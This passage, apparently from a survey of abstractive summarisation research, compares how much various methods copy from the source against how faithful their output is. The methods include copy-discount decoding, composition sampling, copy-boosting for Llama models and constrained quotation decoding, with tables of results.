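| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Loss Truncation looks almost four points more faithful than ordinary BART, but a model trained on references that copy more would have done about as well. The selector takes one summary from each of the four control models, scores them with a version of FactCC trained on the human judgments, and picks the least copied one that passes. It is less than one point more faithful than ordinary BART, but it copies much less. With 200 articles per system, a difference of 2.5 points could be due to chance. DAE training did improve faithfulness on Wikihow by more than extra copying would explain,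 so its benefit varies with the data.

When Ladhak and colleagues used human judgments to choose among the four summaries, faithfulness reached 98% with a copied share of only 64%. The four therefore usually included a faithful summary in fresh wording, and recognising it was harder than producing it.

Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, vary the amount of copying during decoding, so one trained model is enough. Their decoder multiplies the probability of a summary by a discount for each copied fragment:

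`discount = 2^(−|f|² / h²)`

With h set to 4, a copied fragment of four words halves the probability, and one of eight words divides it by 16. Using the inverse of this penalty as a reward makes the model copy more. The abstractiveness measure combines the shares of copied sequences of one to four words with the longest sequence of words shared in the same order. Annotators judged one sentence from each of 600 summaries per setting.

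Under normal decoding, annotators accepted 91.2% of sentences from a BART model trained on CNN/DailyMail and 45.3% from one trained on XSum. At 50% abstractiveness, the rates estimated from trend lines are 84.4% and 56.7%. The gap shrinks from 46 points to 28, so differences in how much the models copy account for roughly 40% of it. The rest presumably reflects what each model learned from its training summaries.

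The same study compares five systems on CNN/DailyMail, two of which first select content from the source and then generate text from it. The adjusted score is (2 × factuality + abstractiveness) / 3.

| System | Abstractiveness | Factuality | Adjusted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BART | 16.8% | 91.2% | 66.4 |
| BertSum | 14.1% | 90.0% | 64.7 |
| Pointer-generator | 5.5% | 92.5% | 63.5 |
| AbsRL (selects first) | 18.9% | 81.5% | 60.6 |
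| BottomUp (selects first) | 17.2% | 67.3% | 50.6 |

The pointer-generator has the highest factuality, but it also copies the most. Giving factuality twice the weight of abstractiveness is arbitrary, but BART would stay ahead of the pointer-generator until factuality counted almost nine times as much. BottomUp and AbsRL copy about as much as BART but are 24 and 10 points less factual, respectively. Selecting content from the source therefore does not make the generated text reliable, though selection may not be what made these two systems less factual, because BART had far more pretraining.

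The main template studies did not include this kind of control. Shah and colleagues report how much Nutri-bullets copies but give no such figure for its baselines. They compared it with a purely extractive summariser, but only on the share of the reference's entity pairs that each system included (40% against 26%). An extractive system would probably have scored high on faithfulness too, and its score would have helped to show how much of Nutri-bullets' advantage is due to copying. TempLM's source is a table, so the copied share of a description is less meaningful.

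Systems that fix only entities benefit less from copying, since most of their words are new. Nutribullets Hybrid's entity-pair score rises when it repeats its input, so a fair control would be a free generator that copies as many words from the abstracts as Nutribullets Hybrid does, with people judging whole sentences.

### Sampling the plan instead of the words

Some uses need several different summaries of one document. Beam search tends to give nearly identical ones, so systems often use nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 95%. One unlucky draw can ruin a sentence, as in a summary about the footballers Eden Hazard and Santi Cazorla that included the phrase "Santi Cazor halibut".

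Narayan, Simões and colleagues (2022), in *A Well-Composed Text is Half Done! Composition Sampling for Diverse Conditional Generation*, confine the randomness to the entity plan. Using FROST, they sample a plan c for the document d and then use beam search to write the most probable summary s:

`sample c from p(c | d), then choose s to maximise p(s | c, d)`

One sampled plan for the football article starts with Hazard and Cazorla, and another starts with Chelsea. The resulting summaries present the facts in different orders, and neither contains an out-of-place word.

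The table shows results for 50 XSum articles whose reference summaries name entities missing from the source. Annotators rated, on a scale of 1 to 4, how faithful the summaries were and how much the two summaries in each pair differed. "Deletion" again means removing unsupported entities from the plan.

| Method | Faithfulness | Diversity | Distinct summaries out of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
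| FROST, beam search | 2.63 | – | – |
| FROST, beam search with deletion | 2.78 | – | – |
| FROST, nucleus sampling | 2.11 | 3.08 | 5.0 |
| FROST, composition sampling | 2.37 | 2.73 | 4.7 |
| FROST, composition sampling with deletion | 2.75 | 2.25 | 3.5 |

Composition sampling with deletion was almost as faithful as the best beam search, but it lost much of its diversity, though not all. Some plans probably differ only in an invented name, and deleting the name makes them identical. The diversity ratings also overstate how diverse nucleus sampling is, because an invented name makes two summaries look more different and the annotators did not see the article.

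The loss was smaller on CNN/DailyMail, where a program has less to delete. With deletion, the method produced 4.9 distinct summaries out of five and scored 3.89 for faithfulness, against 3.94 for the best beam search. Narayan and colleagues did not control for copying, so some of the gain in faithfulness could come from wording closer to the source.

### The trade-off in recent language models

Encouraging a large language model to copy still makes its wording less original. *BLooP* (Iyer and Caragea, 2026) raises the score of any token that follows the previous token somewhere in the source. For Llama 3.1 8B, it adds 3 to the score, which multiplies the token's odds by about 20. On CNN/DailyMail, the model then used 2.0% of the reference's novel words (those not in the article), down from 4.0%.

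Annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries and found no difference in readability in any pair. They judged the method's summary more faithful in 18% of pairs and less faithful in 8%, with 74% tied. That is nine pairs against four, a difference that could easily be chance, although the paper calls it a significant improvement.

Long and colleagues tested the words between copied passages more directly, in answers to questions about supplied documents. One method only selects and reorders sentences from the documents, and another adds short generated transitions between them. A third has the model repeatedly revise its answer to copy more, but doesn't require it to keep any sentence intact. The table shows two of the four models they tested. The faithfulness score averages two automatic measures, and lower perplexity suggests more fluent text.

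| Method | Faithfulness, Llama 3.1 8B | Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | Faithfulness, DeepSeek-V3 | Perplexity, DeepSeek-V3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free answer with citations | 77.4 | 25.2 | 74.6 | 31.3 |
| Copied sentences only | 91.4 | 29.2 | 91.0 | 40.3 |
| Copied sentences with generated transitions | 82.0 | 20.5 | 80.5 | 32.8 |
| Repeated revision towards copying | 88.7 | 21.1 | 88.9 | 26.1 |

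The transitions made the answers more fluent but lowered faithfulness by about ten points. The drop was smaller for Qwen2.5 72B, and the transitions slightly helped Mistral 7B. When a language model judged the answers for distorted claims and false causal links, DeepSeek's answers with transitions ranked below its free answers. This fits the pattern in summaries with fixed entities, where false statements often occur in the connecting text. Repeated revision balanced fluency and faithfulness better than either strict method, although the automatic faithfulness measures may favour copied wording.

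A strict rule is easier to justify where exact wording matters, as in aircraft maintenance. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoder that lets a model write freely until it opens a quotation, then allows only tokens that continue a passage in the retrieved documents or close the quotation. Quotations became almost perfectly accurate, whereas with existing methods that lack this rule, fewer than 40% matched the source exactly in technical subjects. The rule somewhat lowered scores on fluency-oriented metrics. A model can still introduce an exact quotation with a false claim, as it can with templates that insert whole source sentences.

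Extra reasoning does not reliably remove the trade-off. Yuan and Zhang found that prompts with explicit reasoning steps often made summaries more like the references but less faithful. Models trained to reason internally tended to do the opposite, and allowing them to reason for longer sometimes reduced factual consistency.

Leaving things out can also make a system look more faithful. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), a length limit cut a 70B Llama model's rate of unfaithful output from 9.0% to 5.6%, but a shorter summary has less room for errors. The limit raised Jais-70B's rate from 15.7% to 18.2%.

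The same problem affects templates with few slots. A template system that makes three claims, all true, has a faithfulness of 100%. A free generator that makes ten claims, nine of them true, scores 90% but gives the reader three times as much correct information. Whether the extra information is worth one false claim depends on what the summary is for, because an error about a drug dose matters more than one about a football transfer.
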